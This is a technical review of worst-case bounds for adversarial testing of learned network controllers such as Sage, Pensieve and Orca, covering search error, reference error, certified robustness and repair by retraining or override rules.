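Hè and colleagues state the theorem as R(ẽ) ≥ R(e*) − ε − δ(e*) and say this makes the found gap a lower bound on the worst case. But the inequality rearranges to R(e*) ≤ R(ẽ) + ε + δ(e*), which is an upper bound on the worst case. The found gap is a lower bound because no gap can exceed the maximum, which requires no assumption about the search.

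The theorem also assumes that a largest gap exists. Hè and colleagues call their assumptions mild, and this one is mild for Sage because its score has a limited range. For Pensieve, it holds only if the feasible set has a minimum bandwidth. On a link so slow that stalls determine the score, halving the bandwidth doubles the gap, so without a minimum the gap could grow without limit.

### A worked example

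Sage's score has three terms, which together keep the score between −0.15 and 0.85 per step. Suppose Sage averages 0.30 on the found trace and BBR, the best of the three references, averages 0.85. The measured gap would be 0.55.

| What the tester knows about the errors | Worst-case gap is at least | Worst-case gap is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| δ is 0.05, ε is unknown | 0.55 | 1.00 |
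| ε is 0.10, δ is 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| ε is 0.10, δ is 0 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The lower bound is the same in every row. The ceiling of 1.00 is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores, which the tester knew before running any tests. A small δ doesn't lower that ceiling as long as ε could be large.

Hè and colleagues report no value for ε or δ. Their results for Sage therefore come with a lower bound and no useful ceiling.

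### What makes a found trace good evidence

Anyone with the controller, the emulator and the trace can check the lower bound by rerunning them. The check doesn't depend on how the search worked, but both scores have to be right.

In the theorem, a score is an average over all the ways a run might turn out, but a tester has to estimate that average from a few noisy runs. Suppose that, on another trace, ten new runs of Sage average 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.06, and ten new runs of BBR average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.04. The measured gap is 0.55, with a standard error of √(0.06²/10 + 0.04²/10), or about 0.023. The one-sided 95% confidence limit lies about 0.04 below the measured gap, so the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the worst-case gap is at least 0.51.

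The runs must be new because a search tends to pick traces that scored high partly by luck. The tester should also choose the reference beforehand. The bound is still valid if the reference isn't the best policy in Π, since the gap to any policy in Π is at most the gap to the best, but it may be weaker. The theorem also requires *e* to be a fixed sequence of link conditions. REGUARD's adversary reacts to the controller during the search, so the tester has to record the conditions and replay them unchanged.

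The reference's score also has to come from one continuous run. This holds for Sage because BBR, Cubic and NewReno each keep their own connection throughout. For the load balancer Park, REGUARD starts every reference from a copy of the same simulator state and runs it over a window of arriving jobs. If the next window starts from Park's state again, the window scores add up to a total that no single reference achieved.

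The same question applies to Pensieve's planner, which plans from the buffer level at the start of each window. Suppose Pensieve streams at 1,850 kbps over a steady 2 Mbps link with 13 seconds in its buffer. A five-chunk planner can switch to 2,850 kbps, use up 8.5 seconds of buffer and score 4 points more than Pensieve. If every window restarts from Pensieve's buffer, nine windows add up to a gap of at least 36 points. A single plan for all 45 chunks could gain only about 10, because the link can't sustain 2,850 kbps. The measured gap would then exceed the true gap, so it would not be a valid lower bound. The effect on REGUARD's largest Pensieve gaps is probably small, because they occur on links with almost no bandwidth, where a few seconds of buffer matter little compared with hours of stalling. Replaying the planner's choices as one session would show whether the measured gap is achievable.

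### How large the search error can be

The search error ε is the largest measured gap in the feasible set minus the measured gap on the found trace. A tester would already have to know the largest measured gap to calculate ε, so they can't use the theorem to estimate the worst case from a search result unless they get a value for ε some other way.

Hè and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the theorem is conditional and that they don't claim a reinforcement-learning search always gets within a given ε. The theorem holds equally for a randomly drawn trace, with whatever ε that trace has. Their overview is less careful on this point, because it attributes the formal bound to REGUARD maximising regret directly instead of sampling at random. Sage's average gap on random traces was 40.66%, so at least one of those traces had a gap at least that large and already established a lower bound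 of about 41%. REGUARD's worst trace raised the bound to 70.21%, but that improvement is an experimental result that the theorem doesn't guarantee.

They also describe ε as depending on how well the search has converged. A search has converged when further training no longer improves the adversary, which can happen because the adversary has settled on one damaging pattern and stopped trying others. In CCLab, Chen and colleagues trained each adversary until it converged, but their tests of every controller on all six traces show what the searches missed.

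| Controller | Use of capacity on the trace made against it | Lowest use on any of the six traces | Target of that trace | Search missed at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | 85.49% | 83.45% | TCP Illinois | 2.0 points |
| Cubic | 86.79% | 75.68% | Vegas | 11.1 points |
| TCP Illinois | 83.60% | 80.25% | Vegas | 3.4 points |
| TCP LP | 75.40% | 55.95% | Canopy | 19.5 points |
| Vegas | 48.42% | 48.42% | Vegas | 0 |
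| Canopy | 82.72% | 82.72% | Canopy | 0 |

Four of the six controllers did worse on a trace made against another controller than on the trace made against them. For LP, the search's own trace caused only about a third of the loss that another controller's trace caused, and for Cubic less than half. The zeros for Vegas and Canopy show only that none of the other five traces was worse for them, so their searches may also have missed worse traces.

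CCLab's floor on queueing delay complicates the comparison. On all four transferred traces, the controller's average delay stayed above its floor, so these traces would have been eligible. But CCLab's adversary also loses reward whenever the delay is below the floor. Cubic's average delay was 43.9 milliseconds on the trace made against Cubic itself, but only 15.4 on the trace made against Vegas, not far above its floor of 12.3. The penalty may have led the adversary trained against Cubic to avoid traces like the Vegas one. LP's average delay, by contrast, was about 10 milliseconds on both traces, so a difference in average delay can't explain why the search missed 19 points.

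Noise could also explain the smaller differences. Chen and colleagues average three runs per trace but don't report how much the runs varied. They give Canopy's utilisation on the trace made against Orca as 87.67% in one table and 86.67% in another, which may reflect separate runs or a typing error. Either way, the two-point difference for Orca is much less reliable than the differences for Cubic and LP.

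REGUARD's results for Pensieve also leave room for a large search error. The largest gap it found was about 138,000 points (a base-10 logarithm of 5.14). That is almost exactly twice 68,800, the number of points lost by requesting one chunk at 4,300 kbps instead of 300 kbps on a 0.001 Mbps link. Making this mistake three times in a trace would give a gap of about 206,000 points, and making it for all 48 chunks would give about 3.3 million. REGUARD's search can't rule out gaps this large, though Pensieve may never do so badly on average.

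### The reference error depends on the reference class

For Sage, Π could contain only BBR, Cubic and NewReno. REGUARD runs all three and keeps the best score, so the reference error is zero apart from measurement noise. The theorem then applies only to Sage's gap to those three programs.

Π could instead contain every possible way of choosing a sending rate. Then δ is the amount by which the best of these beats the three programs. Nobody knows that amount. Hè and colleagues argue that it is small but don't measure it.

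They use both meanings of Π. They define the practical reference as the best policy in Π, which makes δ zero, but they also write that adding heuristics to Π reduces δ. If Π is the portfolio, adding a program leaves δ at zero and may raise the worst-case gap, because the controller is then compared with one more program. Adding a program can reduce δ only if Π is the larger class and the portfolio is a sample from it.

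The theorem uses δ(e*), the reference error on the true worst trace, so with the larger class the tester also has to know δ on a trace the search may not have found. Suppose that on some trace Sage scores 0.20, the best of the three programs scores 0.35, and an ideal sender would score 0.80. The true gap is 0.60, but REGUARD measures 0.15 and ranks this trace below the one with a measured gap of 0.55. Checking that BBR was nearly perfect on the found trace would not reveal the reference error of 0.45 on the other one.

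Hè and colleagues say an advantage is that the reference has to be accurate only on e*. Since nobody can identify e* without solving the original problem, a tester in practice needs a limit on δ that holds for every trace. Their corollary for this case replaces δ(e*) with such a limit, but they don't give a value for it either.

For Pensieve, a tester could remove nearly all of this error by using a whole-session planner as the search's reference. Such a planner uses dynamic programming to find close to the best possible score on any streaming trace. δ would then be near zero even for the larger class, although the gap would still include the value of knowing the future.

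### Which of REGUARD's figures the bound covers

The theorem is about the difference between two scores, but the published results are in other units. In an earlier version of the paper, Hè and colleagues explain that the figures for Sage and Park give the fraction of achievable performance that the controller failed to reach. For Pensieve, they report logarithms.

A found trace gives a lower bound in any of these units, because the largest gap can't be smaller than an observed one. The upper limit doesn't carry over between units in the same way. Suppose Sage scores 0.40 and its reference 0.80 on one trace, and they score 0.12 and 0.40 on another. The difference in scores is larger on the first trace (0.40 against 0.28), but the relative gap is larger on the second (70% against 50%). A search could therefore find nearly the largest difference and still miss the largest relative gap.

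Logarithms preserve the order of the traces but make errors look small. If a search missed a trace with twice the gap of the one it found, their logarithms would differ by only 0.30, the same as the difference between REGUARD's average of 4.84 for Pensieve and its maximum of 5.14.

In the earlier version, Hè and colleagues describe the adversary's reward as "solvability-weighted regret", although the equation they cite for it contains no weight. The current version drops the phrase. If the search did weight the gap, getting close to the best weighted score wouldn't guarantee a small ε for the unweighted gap in the theorem.

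The headline figures are averages over many found traces, while the theorem concerns a single trace. An average is a valid lower bound on the worst case, but the maximum is a tighter one. The maximum is also the figure most likely to be inflated by luck, so it most needs new runs. For Park, the average was 43.49% and the maximum 203.80%. Park's relative gap can exceed 100% because its score is the total time that jobs spend in the system, where lower is better. The maximum therefore probably means that jobs took about three times as long in total as under the reference. In another comparison, Hè and colleagues give the average for the unprotected Park as 33.45% and don't explain why it differs from 43.49%.

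### A certificate that limits the harm

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) also certifies a lower bound, for game-playing and driving programs trained by reinforcement learning. That bound is on the program's reward, so it puts an upper limit on the damage, whereas REGUARD's bound means the worst-case damage is at least that large. An engineer who confused the two could mistake REGUARD's bound for a guarantee that the controller never fails worse.

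The adversary in CROP adds an error of limited size to each observation and leaves the environment alone. The programs that Wu and colleagues test estimate the total future reward of each action and take the action with the highest estimate. CROP adds random noise to the observation many times, averages the resulting estimates and picks the action with the highest average. These averages can change only gradually as the observation changes, so a small enough error can't alter the decision. The largest error that is certain to be harmless is at least

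r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)],

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, q₁ and q₂ are the averages for the best and second-best actions rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If q₁ is 0.8, q₂ is 0.6 and σ is 0.1, no error smaller than about 0.029 can change the action. Because the averages come from random samples, the guarantee holds with a confidence level that the tester chooses.

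To cover a whole run, CROP lists every action that an error of the permitted size could cause in each state and follows all of them. The lowest total reward among these runs is the certified lower bound. If errors can change just one decision, and the two possible runs score 21 and 15, the bound is 15. The method works only when the environment is deterministic, meaning that the same actions always lead to the same result. The number of runs can double at each vulnerable decision, and the same exponential growth prevents testers from trying every trace. CROP avoids some of the work by discarding branches and reusing earlier results.

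Wu and colleagues also have a method that doesn't list the runs. It runs the program repeatedly with random noise and no adversary, and uses a low percentile of those rewards as a floor for a higher percentile under attack. For a run of H decisions with errors of size at most ρ, the *p*-th percentile under attack is at least the *p′*-th percentile without it, where

p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ρ√H/σ).

With 100 decisions, errors of up to 0.01 and σ of 0.1, the median under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the noisy runs. A simpler bound on the average reward is much looser. In the same example, with possible rewards from 0 to 100, it subtracts about 80 points.

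The percentile method also weakens as runs get longer. Over 5,000 decisions, as in the 50-second Sage trace, the same settings would require a percentile of less than one in a trillion, which is too small to estimate from runs.

Wu and colleagues compared their certified lower bounds with the rewards that programs earned under real attacks, mostly in the Atari games Freeway and Pong. No attack pushed the reward below its certified bound. For the method that follows every run, the bound and the attacked reward were equal over a wide range of error sizes, so the worst possible reward there was known exactly. In Pong, however, the same method gave a useful bound only for small errors. Some programs earned the same reward under attack but had very different bounds, so they would have looked equally robust if judged by the attacks alone.

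These certificates don't transfer directly to network traces. They cover bounded errors in what a program observes, whereas REGUARD changes the network itself, which can alter every later observation by a large amount. They also apply to a version of the program that averages over noise added to its inputs. A deployed program can add that noise itself, but nobody can add the same noise to an internet link. If a tester applied the percentile method to bandwidths, the result would describe the typical gap over randomly disturbed versions of a trace, and the gap on the exact trace could still be much larger.

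### What an upper limit on the gap would require

One trace is enough to establish a lower bound on the worst-case gap, but an upper limit has to hold for every trace in the feasible set. One way to get an upper limit is to prove a minimum for the controller's score and a maximum for the reference's. No sender can score more than 0.85 per step on Sage's formula, so if a verifier proved that Sage never averages less than 0.20, the gap could never exceed 0.65. If a search had also found a trace with a gap of 0.55, the worst case would lie between 0.55 and 0.65, and the search error would be at most 0.10.

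Arun and colleagues proved a lower bound of this kind for the hand-written controller Copa, showing that it always uses at least half of the capacity on one model of a network path. Proofs about a learned controller's individual decisions don't provide such a bound, because they don't limit how low the total score of a run can be.

The limit can be too loose when its floor and ceiling come from different traces. Sage's lowest score probably occurs on a link so bad that no sender could get near 0.85. A tighter proof would need to compare the two programs on the same trace, which requires a model of both.

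### What the bound leaves out

The bound applies only to the feasible set. If an operator later admits more traces, the lower bound still holds because the found trace remains in the set, but an upper limit for the old set is no longer guaranteed. If the operator removes traces, the upper limit still holds, but the lower bound is guaranteed only if the found trace remains. For instance, raising the minimum bandwidth for streaming to 0.2 Mbps would exclude the 0.001 Mbps links behind REGUARD's largest Pensieve gaps, and the tester would need a new trace to support any lower bound.

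Lower and upper bounds on the worst case don't measure how often the trace occurs. A gap of 0.55 in one session out of 10,000 lowers the average score by 0.000055, while a gap of 0.05 in every tenth session lowers it by 0.005, about 90 times as much. An operator deciding what to fix first would need both the gaps and the frequencies. The frequencies would have to come from measurements of the operator's own network, because an adversary picks traces for the damage they do, regardless of how often they occur.

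The scores also depend on the emulator or simulator that produced them. Hè and colleagues ran their experiments on one server with 40 logical processors, and REGUARD runs Sage and its three references at the same time. Ahmed and colleagues found that even two simultaneous emulations can lower the measured throughput. Interference might affect Sage more than BBR, because Sage has to run a neural network every 10 milliseconds. Its decisions took 41% of that time on average, but some could still have been late. Replaying the found traces with one program running at a time would show whether interference matters, and replaying them on physical links would test the emulator.

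## What happens when controllers are repaired with found traces

Engineers can use found traces to repair a learned controller by adding them to its training set and adjusting the neural network's weights, or by leaving the weights alone and adding rules that override the network in risky states. Both methods have reduced losses on traces like the ones the search found. There is much less evidence about what a new search would find after the repair.

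### Retraining on found traces

Genet trains the controller for ten iterations, searches for settings where the controller trails a hand-written baseline by the most, and then draws 30% of its training environments from those settings and 70% from the previous mix. It changes the mix nine times and restarts the search each time, because retraining can change which settings the controller handles poorly.

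Each change cuts the original training conditions to 70% of their previous share, so after nine changes they make up about 4% of the mix (0.7⁹), although Xia and colleagues put the figure at about 10%. A controller trained this way could forget how to handle ordinary networks, but Xia and colleagues saw only mild forgetting. When they reserved a minimum share for the original conditions, performance got worse.

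Genet's controllers scored higher on average than conventionally trained ones in new environments from the training ranges, by 8% to 25% in streaming and 14% to 24% in congestion control. But Xia and colleagues say that Genet doesn't guarantee robustness against an adversary. Its congestion controller also did worse than the baselines on a real internet path with a deeper queue than any in its training.

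A controller can get worse when the traces added to its training are the ones where it falls furthest below the optimum. In one streaming example, the gap to the optimum was larger on a set of traces with small, frequent changes in bandwidth than on a set with larger, rarer ones. Training on the first set barely raised the score on that set and lowered it on the second. Training on the second set, where a hand-written controller clearly outperformed the learned one, raised the score on both.

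Retraining may be unable to close some gaps. Aurora has to collect perhaps 10 to 50 acknowledgements before it changes its rate, while Cubic and BBR can respond to each one. New weights can't remove that delay when capacity suddenly drops.

Chen and colleagues retrained Orca with traces from CCLab, starting from the existing weights and keeping Orca's reward and network design. Each time training moved to a new trace, they picked an adversarial one with 20% probability.

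| Test traces | Utilisation before | Utilisation after | Queueing delay before | Queueing delay after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.49% | 91.66% | 61.54 ms | 57.83 ms |
| Random | 95.58% | 94.65% | 12.65 ms | 12.86 ms |
| Synthetic | 94.11% | 95.12% | 14.18 ms | 21.03 ms |
| Recorded mobile networks | 83.21% | 83.89% | 29.41 ms | 30.09 ms |

After the repair, Orca's utilisation rose by six points on the adversarial trace, and its queue was slightly shorter. Utilisation changed by about a point or less on the other traces, but queueing delay on the synthetic traces rose by 48%, which would matter for a video call. Chen and colleagues don't say whether the adversarial test trace was also in the training pool. If it was, part of the gain may be specific to that trace.

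The result also depends heavily on the share of adversarial traces.

| Adversarial share | Utilisation on random traces | Utilisation on the adversarial trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.58% | 85.49% |
| 10% | 82.32% | 80.11% |
| 20% | 90.82% | 91.66% |
| 50% | 69.59% | 88.74% |
| 80% | 33.72% | 90.35% |
| 100% | 34.15% | 57.23% |

Retraining Orca with 10% adversarial traces made it worse on both random and adversarial traces. Retraining it only on adversarial traces made it much worse, even on those traces. Chen and colleagues chose 20% after comparing these results, so the gain at that setting is probably somewhat inflated. They also give two figures for the retrained Orca on random traces, 94.65% and 90.82%. If the lower one is right, retraining lowered Orca's result there by nearly five points instead of one.

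*Plume* (Patel, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) retrains controllers on recorded traces without searching for new ones. It groups the traces by their features and changes how often training uses each group. A simple version splits recordings from Puffer at an average throughput of 0.98 Mbps and draws equally from both groups, although fewer than 6.5% of the recordings fall below that threshold. The resulting controller did better on slow connections without losing performance overall.

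Gelato, a new streaming controller trained with the full method, ran on Puffer for more than a year and stalled 78% less than Fugu. Part of that improvement may come from Gelato's design rather than its training, but the result was measured with real viewers, and neither CCLab nor REGUARD has such evidence. However, rebalancing can't prepare a controller for conditions that the recordings lack.

### Rules that override the controller

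REGUARD leaves the controller's weights unchanged. Hè and colleagues run the controller and its reference on the found traces and record what each does. If the gap between the two over a whole trace exceeds a threshold and the reference does better from a given state, they mark that state as risky. They label it "back off" if the controller was too aggressive and "push harder" if it was too cautious. If the comparison is unclear, they label the state "abstain".

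A program then searches for combinations of measurements that predict these labels. It describes each measurement relative to its values on normal traces, for example as in the highest 5% or the lowest quarter. While the controller runs, REGUARD compares the current measurements with the learned thresholds, so it doesn't need the reference or knowledge of the future.

One of the rules for Sage is:

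loss has just risen sharply (top 5%), and
the lowest recent loss reading is high (top 5%), and
RTT is low (bottom 25%), and
the delivery rate is very low (bottom 10%)
→ push harder.

The low RTT suggests that there is no long queue, so Sage has probably cut its rate too far in response to the losses. REGUARD adds a fixed amount to Sage's output, within the permitted range. If Sage would otherwise keep its window at 20 packets and this addition makes the window 5% larger at each decision, the window reaches 100 packets after 33 decisions, or a third of a second. Other rules speed Sage up when losses have stopped but its delivery rate is still low.

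A sender that is too fast can produce the same measurements on a link with a very small buffer, because it loses packets without raising the RTT much. When Eliyahu and colleagues tested Aurora with low latency and heavy loss, they required it to slow down. The Sage rule does the opposite in a similar state. It suits links with random loss, but it could make congestion worse on a shared link with a small buffer. REGUARD's tests don't cover shared links.

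For the Sage labels, Hè and colleagues say they compare Sage's and BBR's actions in the same observed state. But the two programs run in separate emulators and soon have different queues and windows, and Hè and colleagues don't explain how they determine what BBR would have done in Sage's state.

For Pensieve, one rule is:

the third-latest throughput reading is low (bottom 25%), and
the second-latest throughput reading is very low (bottom 10%), and
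the latest chunk took very long to arrive (slowest 5%), and
the next chunk at 1,200 kbps is not unusually small (above the bottom 10%)
→ request at most 300 kbps.

The last condition holds for most chunks, so the rule mainly detects several slow downloads in a row. If Pensieve then picks 1,200 kbps, REGUARD replaces it with the allowed bitrate that Pensieve rates highest, and here only 300 kbps is allowed. This also blocks the occasional random choice of a very large chunk, which would be a serious mistake on a link with almost no bandwidth. Another rule requires a bitrate below 750 kbps, so it also allows only 300 kbps, although Hè and colleagues describe it as a ceiling of 750.

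### Rules compared with retraining

REGUARD's first set of rules removed 85% of Pensieve's gap and 80% of Sage's on held-out traces from REGUARD's own search. The rules also helped on traces from other methods. For Sage, they removed 98.5% of the gap on Genet's traces and 90.1% on those from the method of Gilad and colleagues. For Pensieve, they removed 75% on random traces but only 22% on Indago's.

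On normal traces, the rules reduced Pensieve's gap by 19% and Sage's by 33%. Retraining widened Pensieve's gap by up to 24%. The worst retrained version of Sage trailed its reference by roughly 25%, about 15 times the original gap of 1.66%.

These retraining results are compatible with Chen and colleagues' success with Orca. Hè and colleagues fine-tuned each controller on either one family of test traces or all the families together, and list no normal traces in either case. That resembles the 100% setting in CCLab, where Orca's utilisation on random traces fell to 34%. Hè and colleagues also ran 20 rounds of Genet, which does keep some of the earlier training conditions.

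Fine-tuning had another disadvantage for Sage. Hè and colleagues continued training it on recordings of its own behaviour on the difficult traces, whereas the rules drew on examples of what BBR, Cubic or NewReno did when they succeeded. Retraining Sage on recordings of the successful controllers, mixed with normal traces, would have been a fairer comparison. The results show that careless retraining can do serious harm, but not that rules are better than every form of retraining.

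The rules increased the average computing time for Sage's decisions from about 41% of the available 10 milliseconds to at most 50%.

### Searching again after the repair

Hè and colleagues then ran REGUARD's search against the protected controllers. After each round, they learned a new set of rules from the old and new examples together, so that fixing one failure wouldn't undo an earlier fix. The table gives the average gap on the traces from each search. The last column converts Pensieve's base-10 logarithms into QoE points.

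| Search | Sage | Pensieve (log scale) | Pensieve (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 63.84% | 4.84 | about 69,000 |
| Round 1 | 15.28% | 1.93 | 85 |
| Round 2 | 3.82% | 1.22 | 17 |
| Round 3 | 3.78% | 1.24 | 17 |
| Normal traces, before repair | 1.66% | 1.09 | 12 |

This is good evidence of repair. It is better evidence than replaying the old traces, because the adversary could search for ways around the rules. In round 1, it still found a gap of 15.28% for Sage. By round 3, the same kind of search found gaps not far above those on normal traces, though it had once exposed very large failures.

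But the worst case may have shrunk much less than the search results suggest. The gap a search finds is only a lower bound on the worst gap, so finding a smaller one after repair doesn't prove that the worst case improved. Suppose Sage's true worst gap fell from 75% to 60%. A search could still find a gap of 64% before the repair and only 4% after it if the remaining failures required a rare sequence of conditions. Repair can also make searching harder, because when most traces give a small gap, the adversary's reward provides little guidance towards the few that give a large one.

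Pensieve can still fail this way with its rules in place. Suppose the link runs at 10 Mbps until the protected Pensieve requests a chunk at 4,300 kbps, and then falls to 0.001 Mbps. None of the recent measurements was low, so a rule like the one above doesn't apply. The planner, which accounts for the coming drop, requests 300 kbps instead. The gap is about 68,800 points, the same as REGUARD's average before any repair.

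No rule based on past measurements could prevent this loss without giving up high bitrates on fast links. The loss comes from not knowing the future, but it would count in full towards the worst-case gap as Hè and colleagues define it. If their feasible set allows such a drop, the true worst case after round 3 is about 4,000 times the average gap the search found. A limit on how fast bandwidth can change might exclude the drop, but they don't state one for Pensieve's traces.

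They don't report running a different or stronger search against the protected controllers. The traces from Genet, Indago and the 2019 method test whether the rules carry over to other conditions, but they didn't rerun those methods after the repair. A genetic search like AdvNet's, with the same limits and more time, would be a useful independent check. This matters because four of CCLab's six searches missed worse traces that searches against other controllers found.

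Chen and colleagues do not report training a new adversary against the retrained Orca. Their 91.66% result therefore shows that Orca improved on one known trace, but not that a new adversary would hurt it less. They also give no result for the retrained Orca on their existing trace made against TCP Illinois, which had hurt the original Orca more than the trace made against Orca did.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences for programs that play the board game Go, including repeated rounds of adversarial training, and then trained new adversaries against the defended programs. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood the new adversaries. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variants of the old basic strategy. Go differs from congestion control, so this doesn't predict what would happen to Orca,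 but it shows that a program can withstand all the old attacks and still have much the same weakness.
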